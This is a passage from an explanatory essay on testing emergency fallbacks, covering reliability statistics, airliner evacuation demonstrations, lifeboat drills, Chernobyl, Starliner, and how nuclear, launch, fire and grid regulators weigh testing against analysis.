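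Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which people begin with an initial belief and revise it as evidence arrives. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody has any other information about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

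If testers have no other evidence, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To be 50% confident of a billion more, they would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure. If they can test for only 1,000 hours but want to show that the software is likely to run for a million without failing, they must be almost convinced of it before they start.

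Such a conviction might come from experience with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this helps less than people expect. If someone initially knows nothing about how often a development method succeeds, and it then succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A company whose last five designs all met their targets would have a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of meeting its next target. This calculation assumes that the new design is similar to the old ones, the same assumption that misled the Genesis engineers when they trusted an inherited design.

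The same formula gives a probability of two-thirds after one successful test of a fallback. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 10%, because two-thirds is an average over every success rate from 0 to 100%, with each assumed equally likely at the start, while 10% is a cautious lower bound. On the same starting assumptions, one success raises the probability that the fallback meets a 95% target from 5% to just under 10%, which is encouraging but far from sufficient.

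Littlewood and Strigini also considered models that calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts, but engineers often derive these models from the design itself, so the models miss the same problems the design missed. They thought combining several kinds of evidence improves confidence, but not dramatically. Their conclusions were about extremely high reliability, and they accepted that statistical methods can give accurate predictions for more modest targets.

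### Why one test can still matter

These calculations are about how accurately a test can measure a failure rate. A tester may instead want to find out whether the fallback has a serious hidden defect, and a single test can help much more with that.

If 100 out of 1,000 fallback designs that look equally sound on paper contain a hidden systematic fault, a design picked at random has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the fault defeats the fallback every time it is invoked, all 100 faulty designs will fail their first test and the other 900 will pass, so a single success rules the fault out.

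If the fault defeats only one demand in five, about 80 of the faulty designs will pass the first test, along with the 900 sound ones. The chance that a successful design has the fault is then 80 ÷ 980, or about 8%. After ten successes, about 11 faulty designs remain among 911, which is about 1.2%. In general, if the fault defeats a share q of demands, the probability that it is present after n successes is

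0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ + 0.9]

Now suppose engineers simulate each design 10,000 times with a model that omits the fault. The faulty designs will do as well as the sound ones, so the probability remains 10%.

| Type of evidence | No successes yet | 1 success | 10 successes | 45 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests; fault defeats every demand | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Real tests; fault defeats 1 demand in 5 | 10% | 8.2% | 1.2% | Less than 0.001% |
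| Real tests; fault defeats 1 demand in 100 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Simulated runs that omit the fault | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A few real tests are therefore likely to expose a fault that defeats most demands, but likely to miss one that causes trouble only occasionally. Simulation is much better at finding an occasional problem, provided the model includes it. Suppose an unlucky combination of wind and capsule weight causes a bad landing in 2% of aborts. Testers would need 114 real aborts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas 10,000 simulated runs would show it about 200 times.

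The calculation for real tests assumes that the tests are representative, meaning that each is as likely to trigger the fault as a real demand. It also assumes that the test results are independent, that the design does not change between tests, and that observers recognise failures. Random failures would not change the result if they are equally likely with and without the fault.

The initial 10% is a judgement, and much of the disagreement between supporters of testing and supporters of modelling is about that figure. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault that defeats every demand, they also expect the first test to have a 10% chance of exposing it. That would justify an expensive test if lives depended on the fallback. Someone who puts the chance of a fault at 1%, and thinks it would defeat only one demand in five, gives the same test a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it and might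 reasonably spend the money on better models.

The case for Boeing doing an in-flight abort test depended on how likely it was that a fault would defeat many aborts in flight but show up in neither the pad test nor the analysis. NASA evidently considered this unlikely enough to do without the test. SpaceX's successful in-flight test does not show whether NASA was right, because it tested a different capsule.

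The most fragile assumption is that the tests represent real demands. Suppose a fault would make the fallback fail on every real demand, but there is an even chance that some difference in the test conditions would hide it from every test. Of the 100 faulty designs, 50 would then pass the first test, and one success would reduce the probability of a fault from 10% to 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3%. The same 50 would pass every later test under those conditions, so further successes would not reduce the probability any more.

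## When a realistic test is dangerous, and when a safe one is unrealistic

Making a test more realistic often means exposing people to the dangers of a real emergency. Engineers learn most from a test of an airliner's exits if several hundred strangers try to leave a dark cabin at once, but some of them will get hurt. The organisers can prevent injuries by adding light or removing the slides, but the test is then less like a real evacuation. Engineers who favour integrated testing and those who favour modelling disagree about how much danger the extra realism is worth.

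### The 90-second rule

Under US rules, the maker of an airliner with more than 44 seats must show that everyone on board can reach the ground within 90 seconds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25* lists the test conditions. The aircraft's emergency lighting provides almost all the light, only one exit in each pair works, and nobody on board knows in advance which ones. Bags, blankets and pillows partly obstruct the aisles. At least 40% of the passengers must be female and at least 35% over 50, and they carry three life-size dolls in place of infants. Every passenger must be in "normal health", and none may have taken part in a similar test in the previous six months.

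*Aircraft Evacuation Testing* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares this scenario to an aborted take-off at night with no fire, smoke or structural damage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defends the demonstration as a benchmark for comparing aircraft, not as a measure of how quickly people would escape from a real accident.

Even this mild scenario injures people. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, a chapter of the OTA study, reports that seven demonstrations between 1972 and 1980 injured 166 of 2,571 participants, or 6.5%. Twelve more between 1981 and 1991 injured 212 of 3,761, or 5.6%. Most of the injuries were minor, but some people broke bones.

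### The MD-11 demonstrations

In October 1991 McDonnell Douglas held two evacuation demonstrations on the same day to show that its MD-11 could carry 410 passengers. Both took longer than the 90 seconds allowed, and together they injured 47 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Alters the Rules for MD-11 Safety Test* (1993). If each test used about 410 passengers, the injury rate was close to the usual 6%. But one participant, Dorothy Myles, who was paid $49 for the day, tripped at the top of a slide, fell head first and was left paralysed from the neck down. She sued, alleging that nobody had told her about 28 injuries in the first test a few hours earlier.

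These demonstrations were harsher than most. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* explains that the FAA interpreted "dark of night" so strictly that the area outside the aircraft was pitch black, and even the glow of the video monitors was hidden. The cabin crew came from different countries and coordinated poorly. Both conditions could occur in a real emergency, and both probably slowed the evacuation, although OTA does not establish that either caused Myles's fall.

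McDonnell Douglas refused to repeat the test. In December 1992 it instead had passengers run out onto ramps and platforms, with lighting outside. The FAA reduced the time limit to 62 seconds to allow for about 15 seconds to open the doors and inflate the slides, and roughly another 15 for people to hesitate before jumping. The evacuation took 56 seconds and the FAA accepted it. The whole programme, including ten smaller tests with 100 people each, caused four minimal injuries. The company was also able to try different procedures in three evacuations, after which its staff concluded that nine flight attendants could manage the cabin instead of ten.

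Anthony Broderick, an FAA associate administrator, told the Los Angeles Times, "It is the realism, chaos and confusion that we don't want to simulate." C. O. Miller, the government's former chief accident investigator, objected that people often hesitate when they see how far down the slide goes. The FAA's 62-second limit allowed for this hesitation, but the allowance was an assumption, and a test without slides could not show whether it was long enough.

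The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) explains that since 2004 the rules have permitted dim light outside the aircraft and slides inflated before the test begins. Manufacturers may still choose the harsher conditions.

### Analysis instead of a demonstration

A manufacturer can also avoid the full demonstration. Since 1978, the Code of Federal Regulations has allowed a combination of analysis and testing if the FAA finds that it provides equivalent data. The analysis adds up the time taken by each stage of an evacuation at each exit. Suppose a door and its slide take 15 seconds to be ready, and 110 people, the limit for a large exit, then leave at 1.6 per second. The last person reaches the ground after about 84 seconds. At 1.4 people per second, it would take about 94 seconds, so a one-eighth drop in flow is enough for the aircraft to fail.

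The flow rate therefore has to come from good data. In its 2012 guidance, the FAA says it will consider analysis for any new or modified aircraft, partly to reduce injuries, but only with supporting tests. For example, a manufacturer may have to measure how quickly people leave through a new combination of door and slide.

OTA found that manufacturers' calculations usually matched the flow through doors, aisles and slides under test conditions, but predictions for a whole aircraft could be less accurate. An FAA simulation of a Boeing 747 with 527 passengers predicted that evacuation would take 84 seconds, but the demonstration took less than 67. The FAA attributed the difference to the motivation of the passengers and crew. This error was on the safe side, but a 17-second error in the other direction could make a failing aircraft appear to pass.

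An analysis can also leave out the factor in dispute. In 1984 Boeing proposed closing one of the five pairs of exits on some 747s and reducing the maximum number of passengers from 550 to 440. An FAA regional office approved this on the basis of analysis. Flight attendants' unions objected, partly because some passengers would be further from an exit. But the method gave the same evacuation time for both layouts, because each had 110 passengers per pair of exits and the calculation didn't include the distance between exits. After a congressional hearing the head of the FAA opposed the change, and in 1989 the agency barred manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet.

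The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* raises the related objection that if the demonstration has shortcomings, certifying future aircraft by analysis will perpetuate them. For example, if a model uses flow rates measured with healthy volunteers, its predictions will reflect how healthy volunteers evacuate.

### Whether test passengers resemble real ones

US senator Tammy Duckworth has led the recent criticism of evacuation testing. She told WRVO (2024) that FAA tests had included no carry-on baggage, nobody with a disability, and nobody under 18 or over 60. Her description fits a set of FAA research trials on seat size better than it fits the certification demonstration, which has no upper age limit and puts some baggage in the aisles. But the demonstration still excludes people in poor health, and its passengers don't stop to collect their own bags.

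The researchers recruited volunteers for the trials from a group of 775 people and concluded that current seats should not impede evacuation for 99% of the US population. The National Academies' *Peer Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Study* (2025) found that the trials did not support this conclusion. The reviewers thought it understandable that the researchers excluded older people and those with physical limitations for their safety, but were more critical of choices that safety did not require. For example, the volunteers were disproportionately young, and the researchers could have recruited more large people to see whether narrow seats slowed them down.

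This criticism also exposes a weakness in the FAA's benchmark defence. Healthy volunteers may be good enough for comparing two cabins if frailer passengers would slow both evacuations by the same amount. But the comparison is misleading if a cabin feature mainly slows people the test leaves out. For example, narrow seats may hardly slow a thin 30-year-old but greatly slow someone with a stiff hip.

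Congress passed Duckworth's proposal in 2024, requiring the FAA to study how factors such as age, disability and baggage affect evacuations. According to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth and Baldwin Urge FAA to Review How Reduced Crew Size Impacts* (2026), the study was due in May 2025 and was still incomplete a year later. The senators add that the Boeing 787 was approved through analysis of earlier aircraft and never had a full evacuation test. FLYING's *Senator Pushes FAA to Examine Aircraft Evacuation Rules* describes an American Airlines evacuation in Denver that reportedly took much longer than 90 seconds, with passengers carrying luggage. That evacuation shows how far the official test can be from real conditions, though it doesn't show that the aircraft would fail the test.

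### Lifeboat drills

An airliner type may need only one successful demonstration, but a ship's crew must practise with its lifeboats for as long as the ship is in service. The international convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) calls for drills to be as realistic as possible, according to *Lifeboat Drills* from CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers.

The *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), counted 12 deaths and 87 injuries, all during drills or tests, although a table in the review gives 80 injuries. The figures cover 1991 to 1999, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's Hansard. Lifeboat accidents killed as many merchant seafarers as falls overboard or work in confined spaces, the next most common causes. MAIB puts the lifeboat share at 16% of deaths, but 12 of the 85 deaths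 it lists is 14%. It received no reports of anyone using a lifeboat to escape from a ship.

MAIB concluded that the lives saved had not made up for these deaths. That is fair for the ships in its records, but lifeboats are meant for rare disasters, and nine years of one country's reports may easily include none. Outside those records, everyone on the cruise ship *Sun Vista* escaped safely in calm weather in 1999. MAIB recognised that its sample was small and asked for a worldwide study.

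Seven of the 12 deaths involved release hooks. SOLAS requires lifeboats on ships built after 1 July 1986 to have hooks that can open while carrying the boat's weight. MAIB found that crews often reset these hooks incorrectly when recovering a boat after a launch, so one drill could leave the hooks liable to open without warning and kill people in the next.

Some of this danger adds no realism. CHIRP notes that most accidents happen while crews are recovering the lifeboat, which people abandoning a ship never do. Keeping as few people as possible in the boat during recovery would make the drill safer without making it a worse test of an evacuation. Dangerous drills can also weaken the fallback by making crews distrust it. MAIB began its study partly because it had heard that some seafarers no longer felt safe taking part in drills. When a ferry's engine room caught fire, its master had the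 lifeboats ready but sent people through a side door into tugs and rescue boats. MAIB suspected that he did not fully trust the lifeboats.

Since 2006 SOLAS has allowed simulated launches to replace some real ones for free-fall lifeboats, which slide down a ramp and drop into the sea. The crew strap themselves in and operate the release, but a restraint stops the boat from falling. This tests the release mechanism and the crew's knowledge of the procedure, but not the drop. MAIB's list includes an injury from a seat that failed during a free-fall launch. A simulated launch would put much less load on the seat and would probably not reveal such a weakness.

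### Chernobyl and the Space Shuttle

The 1986 Chernobyl accident happened during a test of a fallback. If the plant lost its outside power, its diesel generators would need up to about a minute to take over the cooling pumps. Engineers hoped that a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the pumps in the meantime. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage fell too soon, so staff at Unit 4 tried again on 26 April. They isolated the emergency core cooling system. To be able to repeat the test, they also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped.

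The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 MW of heat, but its power had fallen much lower and the operators could raise it only to about 200 MW. They began the test anyway, even though this type of reactor was unstable at low power. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw caused the control rods to first strengthen the chain reaction in part of the core. The power surged and the reactor exploded.

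The disabled protections do not fully explain the Chernobyl accident. In 1992 a group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency put more weight on the reactor's design and concluded that isolating the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome. The staff had treated the test as an electrical matter and had not properly analysed how the reactor would behave. The EBR-II team had predicted its reactor's behaviour before running its own tests three weeks earlier. Keeping the Chernobyl reactor running during the test also added little realism, because once the turbine lost its steam, its momentum would have driven the pumps in the same way with the reactor shut down.

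A realistic test of one Space Shuttle abort procedure was harder to make safe. If an engine failed early in the climb, the crew could try to return to the launch site. They would have to turn the Shuttle around at several times the speed of sound, use the remaining engines to fly back towards Florida, drop the fuel tank and glide to a runway. Some people at NASA proposed making the first flight, in 1981, a test of this procedure. John Young, the commander, compared the idea to Russian roulette, and NASA rejected it.

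The proposed abort test would have put two astronauts through an untried manoeuvre in a vehicle that had never been launched. NASA could not use dummies instead, as SpaceX later did in its in-flight abort test, because the Shuttle needed pilots. No crew needed the abort in the Shuttle's 135 flights, but that doesn't show it would have worked. NASA had to rely mainly on simulation for as long as the Shuttle flew.

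### Downer's argument about representative tests

People who accept the danger of a realistic test usually do so because they expect it to show what would really happen, without depending on a theory. The sociologist John Downer challenged this idea in *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), a paper about bird-strike tests on jet engines.

Manufacturers fire dead birds into a running engine to show that it can survive a collision or fail safely. They must decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and at which part of the engine. No test can match every possible collision, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. That judgement is a theoretical claim about how birds damage engines. They could check it against more tests or records of real collisions, but would then have to judge whether those were similar enough to future ones. Downer also describes a conflict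 between realism and repeatability. Real bird strikes vary, but regulators need standard conditions to compare engines.

A physical test can't establish that it is representative, as Downer argues. It may still be less likely than a model to miss an unknown effect, because real hardware can reveal one that nobody suspected, as it did in the Crew Dragon explosion. This advantage is lost if the test conditions are wrong.

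Boeing's Starliner is a recent example. Besides the clock fault on its first flight in 2019, the capsule had problems with its thrusters, which are normal equipment, not a fallback. In June 2024, several failed as it approached the International Space Station with its first crew. The Space Review reports that the capsule could not move forward to dock until four of them were working again. NASA later brought Starliner home empty and returned the two astronauts in a SpaceX capsule.

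Manufacturers use qualification tests to prove that a design can withstand the conditions of its mission. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, a NASA investigation published in 2026 found that the propulsion design had allowed hardware to operate outside its qualification limits. A successful test is little evidence of how a thruster will perform in conditions the test never reached. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* lists more representative qualification testing among the lessons learned.

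Starliner supports Downer's argument, but unrepresentative tests were only part of the problem. The Space Review reports that testing before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualification temperature limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, which were about as realistic as a test can be. NASA had evidence of the problem and accepted the risk. According to Aerospace America, the root cause was still unknown when the investigation report came out, so better qualification tests might not have found it.

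### Deciding whether a dangerous test is worthwhile

A test is worth its danger if it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. The harm it can be expected to prevent is

p × s × c × L

where p is the chance that the fallback has a serious hidden fault, s is the chance that the test would reveal it, c is the chance that the owners would then correct it, and L is the harm to expect if the fault remained. The harm caused by the test includes injuries and any new faults it leaves behind, such as a badly reset lifeboat hook.

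Usually a safer test is also available, and the dangerous one has to justify only the additional harm. It does so if

extra harm from the dangerous test < p × (s₁ − s₂) × c × L

where s₁ is the chance that the dangerous test would reveal the fault and s₂ is the chance that the safer one would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new airliner has a 10% chance of a fault that slows evacuations, and that the fault, if left uncorrected, would cause 10 deaths or life-changing injuries over the fleet's lifetime. If the fault is present, a full demonstration with slides has a 60% chance of finding it, and a test with ramps has a 40% chance. The manufacturer corrects every fault it finds. On average, the slides cause one death or life-changing injury per 20 demonstrations, and the ramps cause one per 500 tests.

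| Option | Expected serious harm during the test | Expected serious harm from a missed fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ramps | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.602 |
| Slides | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

On these figures the full demonstration is the best choice. It adds 0.048 to the expected harm during the test but prevents another 0.2 later. The ramp test would be better if the chance of a fault were below 2.4%, or if it found at least 56% of faults instead of 40%. Improving the safe test can therefore be a good alternative to running the dangerous one. The ramp test would also be better if the manufacturer corrected only one in five of the faults found, because the full demonstration would then prevent just 0.04 more harm than the ramp test, which is less than the 0.048 it adds.

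The hardest number to estimate is the chance that each test would reveal the fault, because that depends on how representative the test is. Downer's argument applies here, since engineers have to estimate this chance from their understanding of how the fallback might fail. They can reduce the danger by running the safe test first and fixing any faults it reveals, so that volunteers don't risk injury to expose a fault that a test with a ramp would have revealed.

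The comparison also leaves out the roughly two dozen minor injuries expected among 400 participants. It counts harm to volunteers and passengers equally, even though the volunteers take the risk and other people get most of the benefit. A test could therefore pass this calculation and still be unfair to someone in Myles's position who hadn't been told about the people injured that morning.

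## What regulators accept as proof

Regulators have to decide what evidence to accept before anyone knows whether a particular fallback has a hidden fault. US nuclear rules let developers choose between analysis and testing. Rules for rocket destruct systems and fire protection require someone to operate the equipment. The North American grid standard requires tests of individual power stations but accepts a simulation of the full restart.

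### A choice of methods for new reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a special rule for reactor designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that rely on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for safety. Under section 50.43(e), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, the NRC will approve such a design only if the applicant either meets three conditions together or tests a prototype.

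One condition requires the applicant to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature individually, through "analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof". This wording doesn't favour any of the three views about evidence. A developer could, for example, test a cooling valve on a bench and calculate how much heat the whole system removes. Experience is the option closest to the argument for exercising fallbacks regularly, but a developer could cite past operation without having to keep testing.

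The applicant must also show that "interdependent effects among the safety features" are acceptable. People who favour integrated testing worry most about such effects, one of which shut off the cooling at Fukushima. But the applicant can meet this condition by analysis alone, which will leave out any interaction the analyst didn't think of.

The remaining condition is that there must be enough data on the safety features "to assess the analytical tools" over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. The range must include equilibrium core conditions, the steady mix of new and partly used fuel that a reactor reaches after several refuellings. A developer who relies on calculations therefore still needs measurements, such as those from LOFT, to check them. The NRC decides how much data is enough.

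The alternative is "acceptable testing of a prototype plant" over the same range of conditions, which is the integrated-testing approach. The NRC may impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect people during the tests. These precautions can limit the evidence the tests provide, as they did at EBR-II. The evidence also depends on which accidents are chosen for testing. The tests at China's Shidao Bay plant, for example, did not include a loss of helium.

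A newer rule, section 53.440(a), is part of Part 53, an optional licensing framework for advanced reactors. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a law firm's summary, says Part 53 was published on 30 March 2026, after nearly six years of rulemaking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements*, applicants may use "analysis, appropriate test programs, prototype testing, operating experience, or a combination thereof". Prototype testing is one item in this list, whereas in the older rule it is a complete alternative to the other conditions.

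The newer rule also covers every required design feature, including conventional ones, and the demonstration must consider the conditions a feature will face "throughout the plant's lifetime". A separate paragraph requires designers to evaluate ageing and use the results to plan later equipment checks. Engineers who favour exercising equipment regularly share this concern about decay, but here the designer addresses it largely by prediction. The section doesn't repeat the condition about data for checking analytical tools, because Part 53 covers analysis separately.

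The NRC has since amended both rules to add "an additional means" of demonstrating safety functions. Applicants can now cite an earlier authorization of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, which describes the proposed version, says applicants could also cite the testing associated with that authorization. The testing could be strong evidence if operators had put the demonstration reactor through realistic faults. If the authorization rested mainly on calculations, the applicant would be citing another agency's judgement of a model. The commercial reactor may also differ from the demonstration reactor, so the applicant could repeat the Genesis team's mistake of trusting an inherited design.

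### Destroying a rocket on command

The FAA requires physical tests of a rocket's destruct system, short of destroying the rocket itself. How demanding the tests are depends on the expected number of casualties if the rocket fails in a particular way. If that number exceeds 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such failures, the operator needs a "highly reliable" flight safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough, and at or below 0.001 the FAA doesn't require one.

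For the highest category, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, with "commensurate design, analysis, and testing". Proving this through repeated testing alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure.

The middle category falls under section 450.143, which also covers other safety-critical systems. The operator must "functionally demonstrate" the design under conditions harsher than those it expects in flight. For the hardware that will fly, the operator can either demonstrate that the system works and is free of defects, or combine manufacturing controls with a quality assurance process. Therefore, only the design has to pass a physical test. If the operator chooses quality assurance, its inspectors have to catch mistakes such as the misplaced parachute pin in Boeing's Starliner test.

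The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft published for comment in May 2025, describes one way to comply for single-use systems in the middle category. It is not legally binding, and it leaves out software and the equipment that tracks the rocket. It sets a target of 0.900 reliability at 95% confidence, which can be enough to reduce the risk to the level at which the FAA doesn't require a destruct system. For example, if a failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average, a system that works nine times in ten reduces this to 0.001, which is that level. This calculation leaves out any harm from destroying the rocket.

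Demonstrating the 0.900 reliability target with 95% confidence by repetition alone would take 29 tests without a failure. The draft typically calls for one to three test units of the hardware, and three successes show with the same confidence only that the success rate is at least 37%. The FAA would nevertheless consider the target met if the operator calculates a predicted reliability of at least 0.900 and follows the whole procedure, which combines design rules, component tests, and a test of the complete system before launch. The FAA therefore relies on engineering judgement as well as statistics, including the judgement that a harsh test counts for more than an ordinary one. The test units normally have to survive vibration with about 2.8 times the power used to test flight units, for at least twice as long. They also have to work at temperatures 10°C beyond the hot and cold limits used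 to test flight units.

The operator must run the end-to-end test in the final flight configuration no more than 14 days before the first planned launch date. It must repeat the test after a configuration change, after a lightning strike, or after anyone connects or disconnects a plug or wiring harness. These unusually specific conditions reflect the same concern as the case for exercising fallbacks regularly.

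Even this end-to-end test can't include the explosion, so the draft calls for an analysis showing that the simulator used in place of the real detonator has the same electrical characteristics. Such a test would not have revealed that Starship's charges were too weak.

### Fire protection tested as a whole

Fire protection comes much closer to a full integrated test. The standard is NFPA 4, from the US National Fire Protection Association, which now lists a 2027 edition. An earlier recommended practice, NFPA 3, also covered integrated testing. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Ins and Outs of Integrated Testing*, many members of the committee that wrote it saw a weakness in how people verified that all the parts worked together.

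Security Sales & Integration's *New NFPA Standard Goes the Distance* gives the example of a fire damper, a shutter that stops smoke from spreading through an air duct. An alarm contractor may set off the detector and hear the damper move without checking that it has closed, while the damper's installer may check that it closes without setting off the detector. Smoke could still get through in a building that passes both tests. SecurityInfoWatch's *Integrated Building Systems Testing* describes the same gap in testing fire alarms and the fans that keep smoke out of stairwells, which different people used to test on separate visits.

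Under NFPA 4, an integrated testing agent coordinates a "complete sequential end-to-end test", in the words of the National Fire Sprinkler Association's *NFPA 4, a new world of integration testing is here*. UCSF's *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin #0003* (2026) applies the standard to the university's buildings in San Francisco. It covers alarms, sprinklers, smoke control, lifts, fire doors, pumps, water tanks and emergency generators. The university also requires a mechanical engineer or smoke control consultant to help write the plan for testing smoke control.

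The obligation to run the NFPA 4 test has to come from a law, a code or the building's own design and commissioning documents, not from the standard itself, according to the standard's scope as reproduced by GlobalSpec. NFSA reports that the 2018 editions of several US model codes require the test for new high-rises and buildings with smoke control, if two or more fire protection or life safety systems are linked. An older building could have the same links between systems without any requirement to test them together.

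When the test reveals a defect, the owner must fix it and retest the repair individually, but need not repeat the whole test. That saves money, but it could reintroduce the problem the standard is meant to solve. If an electrician replaces the relay between a detector and a damper, testing the relay alone would not show whether the new wiring goes to the right damper. A good retest would start at the detector and end with someone looking at the damper.

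### Restarting a grid

Each North American grid operator needs a plan for restarting its part of the grid after a blackout. *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3*, issued by NERC, which sets the continent's reliability standards, requires the operator to check this plan at least every five years. The operator can use "analysis of actual events, a combination of steady state and dynamic simulations, or testing", but NERC separately requires periodic tests of the black-start units.

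The check must show that these units can send enough power along the cranking paths, the lines that lead to the next power stations, and can handle the load of the first customers the operator reconnects. A steady-state simulation calculates whether voltages and power flows are acceptable once the system has settled. A dynamic simulation models the seconds after someone closes a switch, which can be the most dangerous part.

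Suppose the spinning parts of a lone black-start unit store 400 megajoules, and the operator connects a town that draws 10 megawatts. Until the turbine responds, the town takes 10 megajoules from the spinning parts every second, 2.5% of the total. The energy varies with the square of the speed, so the unit slows by about 1.25% in the first second, and the frequency falls from 60 Hz to about 59.25 Hz. On an intact grid with thousands of times as much stored energy, the same town would barely change the frequency. A unit can therefore pass a starting test but still fail when it has to supply customers, and the dynamic simulation is supposed to reveal this.

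NERC's *Standard EOP-005-2* (2015) listed "steady state and dynamic simulations" without the words "a combination of". The newer wording adds this phrase, which makes it clearer that an operator who relies on simulation needs both kinds. When staff from NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, reviewed the restoration plans of nine grid organisations, they examined these simulations as well as the written plans (FERC and NERC, 2016).

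The standard allows an operator to verify the whole plan without restarting anything except the black-start units. Its weak point is that the simulation assumes, without a test, that the next station will start once a black-start unit is running. Power Magazine reports that some utilities have voluntarily extended their tests to sending power to the next generating units, then used the results to improve both their plans and their simulation models.

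### Why the rules differ

The table compares these rules with the process industry's standards for proof tests and the US rule on airliner evacuation.

| Sector | Fallback | Accepted evidence | Full invocation required? | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 50.43(e) | Safety features of new reactor designs | Analysis, tests or experience, with data to check the models; or a prototype | No | None in this provision |
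| Nuclear power, 53.440(a) | Required safety features of reactors under Part 53 | Analysis, tests, prototype, operating experience or a combination | No | None in this provision |
| Space launch, 450.143 and draft guidance | Destruct system of lower reliability | Harsh tests of the design; under the draft, also an end-to-end test | No, the charges don't fire | Under the draft: configuration change, work on a connector, lightning |
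| Buildings, NFPA 4 | Linked fire protection systems | End-to-end test | Yes, where a code or the building's documents call for it, but without a real fire | Repair of a defect, for the repaired part |
| Electricity grid, EOP-005-3 | Restart after a blackout | Past events, simulations or testing for the plan; tests of black-start units | No | At least every five years for the plan; periodic for the units |
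| Process industry, IEC 61511 | Automatic shutdown functions | Proof tests of every part, together or separately | No | End of each test interval |
| Airliners | Emergency evacuation | Full demonstration, or analysis with supporting tests | No, if the FAA accepts the analysis | New or modified aircraft |

What regulators accept as proof depends largely on whether the emergency can be staged safely. A tester can set off a smoke detector in an empty building and check that every fan, door and damper responds. But nobody can reasonably black out a region to practise restarting its grid, and a full test of a rocket's destruct system would destroy the rocket.

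Even safe tests use resources. The fire test takes staff time, and each full test of a destruct system uses up a rocket. NASA's requirement for crew escape also reflects this constraint by combining simulation with a few physical tests.

Regulators can accept more analysis as models improve. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that the older rules date from the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers knew less about reactors and lacked today's analytical tools. This is a good reason to trust heat and flow calculations that have been checked against experiments, but a weaker reason to trust an analysis of interdependent effects, because better software doesn't help if the analyst leaves out an interaction.

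Accidents have led to both stricter and looser testing rules. When a fallback fails in an emergency, people tend to call for more testing, as they did after the Iberian blackout. Injuries during tests, such as lifeboat drills and evacuation demonstrations, tend to lead to less testing.

These factors don't fully explain why Section 50.43(e) leaves full-scale tests optional, even for designs that rely on natural processes similar to EBR-II's. The EBR-II tests showed that operators can safely stage at least some accidents in a complete reactor.

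### Whether developers will choose the cheapest method

One objection to flexible rules is that developers will choose the cheapest method, but regulators present savings as an advantage. The FAA (2026) praises its launch rules for offering "more methods of compliance" and reducing costs for both industry and the agency. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of its licensing system, and Nieh told reporters that "the name of the game right now is optionality", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

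A cheap method can be a good one, as the cancelled Genesis centrifuge test shows. The objection to a cheap method is stronger when it leaves out the factor in dispute, as Boeing's analysis of the 747's exits did.

The greater danger is that a developer tries several methods and submits only the favourable result. Suppose a fallback is faulty, and analysis and testing each have a 10% chance of passing it, independently of each other. If the developer must name one method in advance, the faulty fallback has a 10% chance of approval. If the developer can try both and report whichever passes, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the regulator requires success in both, the chance falls to 1%. But if both methods miss the same problem, requiring both may add almost no protection.

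Regulators can therefore allow a choice of methods without accepting selective reporting. Under the FAA's draft guidance, the operator must report a failed test of the destruct system within a day and normally leave the equipment untouched until it has contacted the agency. The operator can't fly until the FAA has approved its account of the cause and any correction. The binding launch rules also require a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software. In nuclear licensing, the condition about data for checking analytical tools prevents a developer from relying on a calculation that nobody has compared with measurements.

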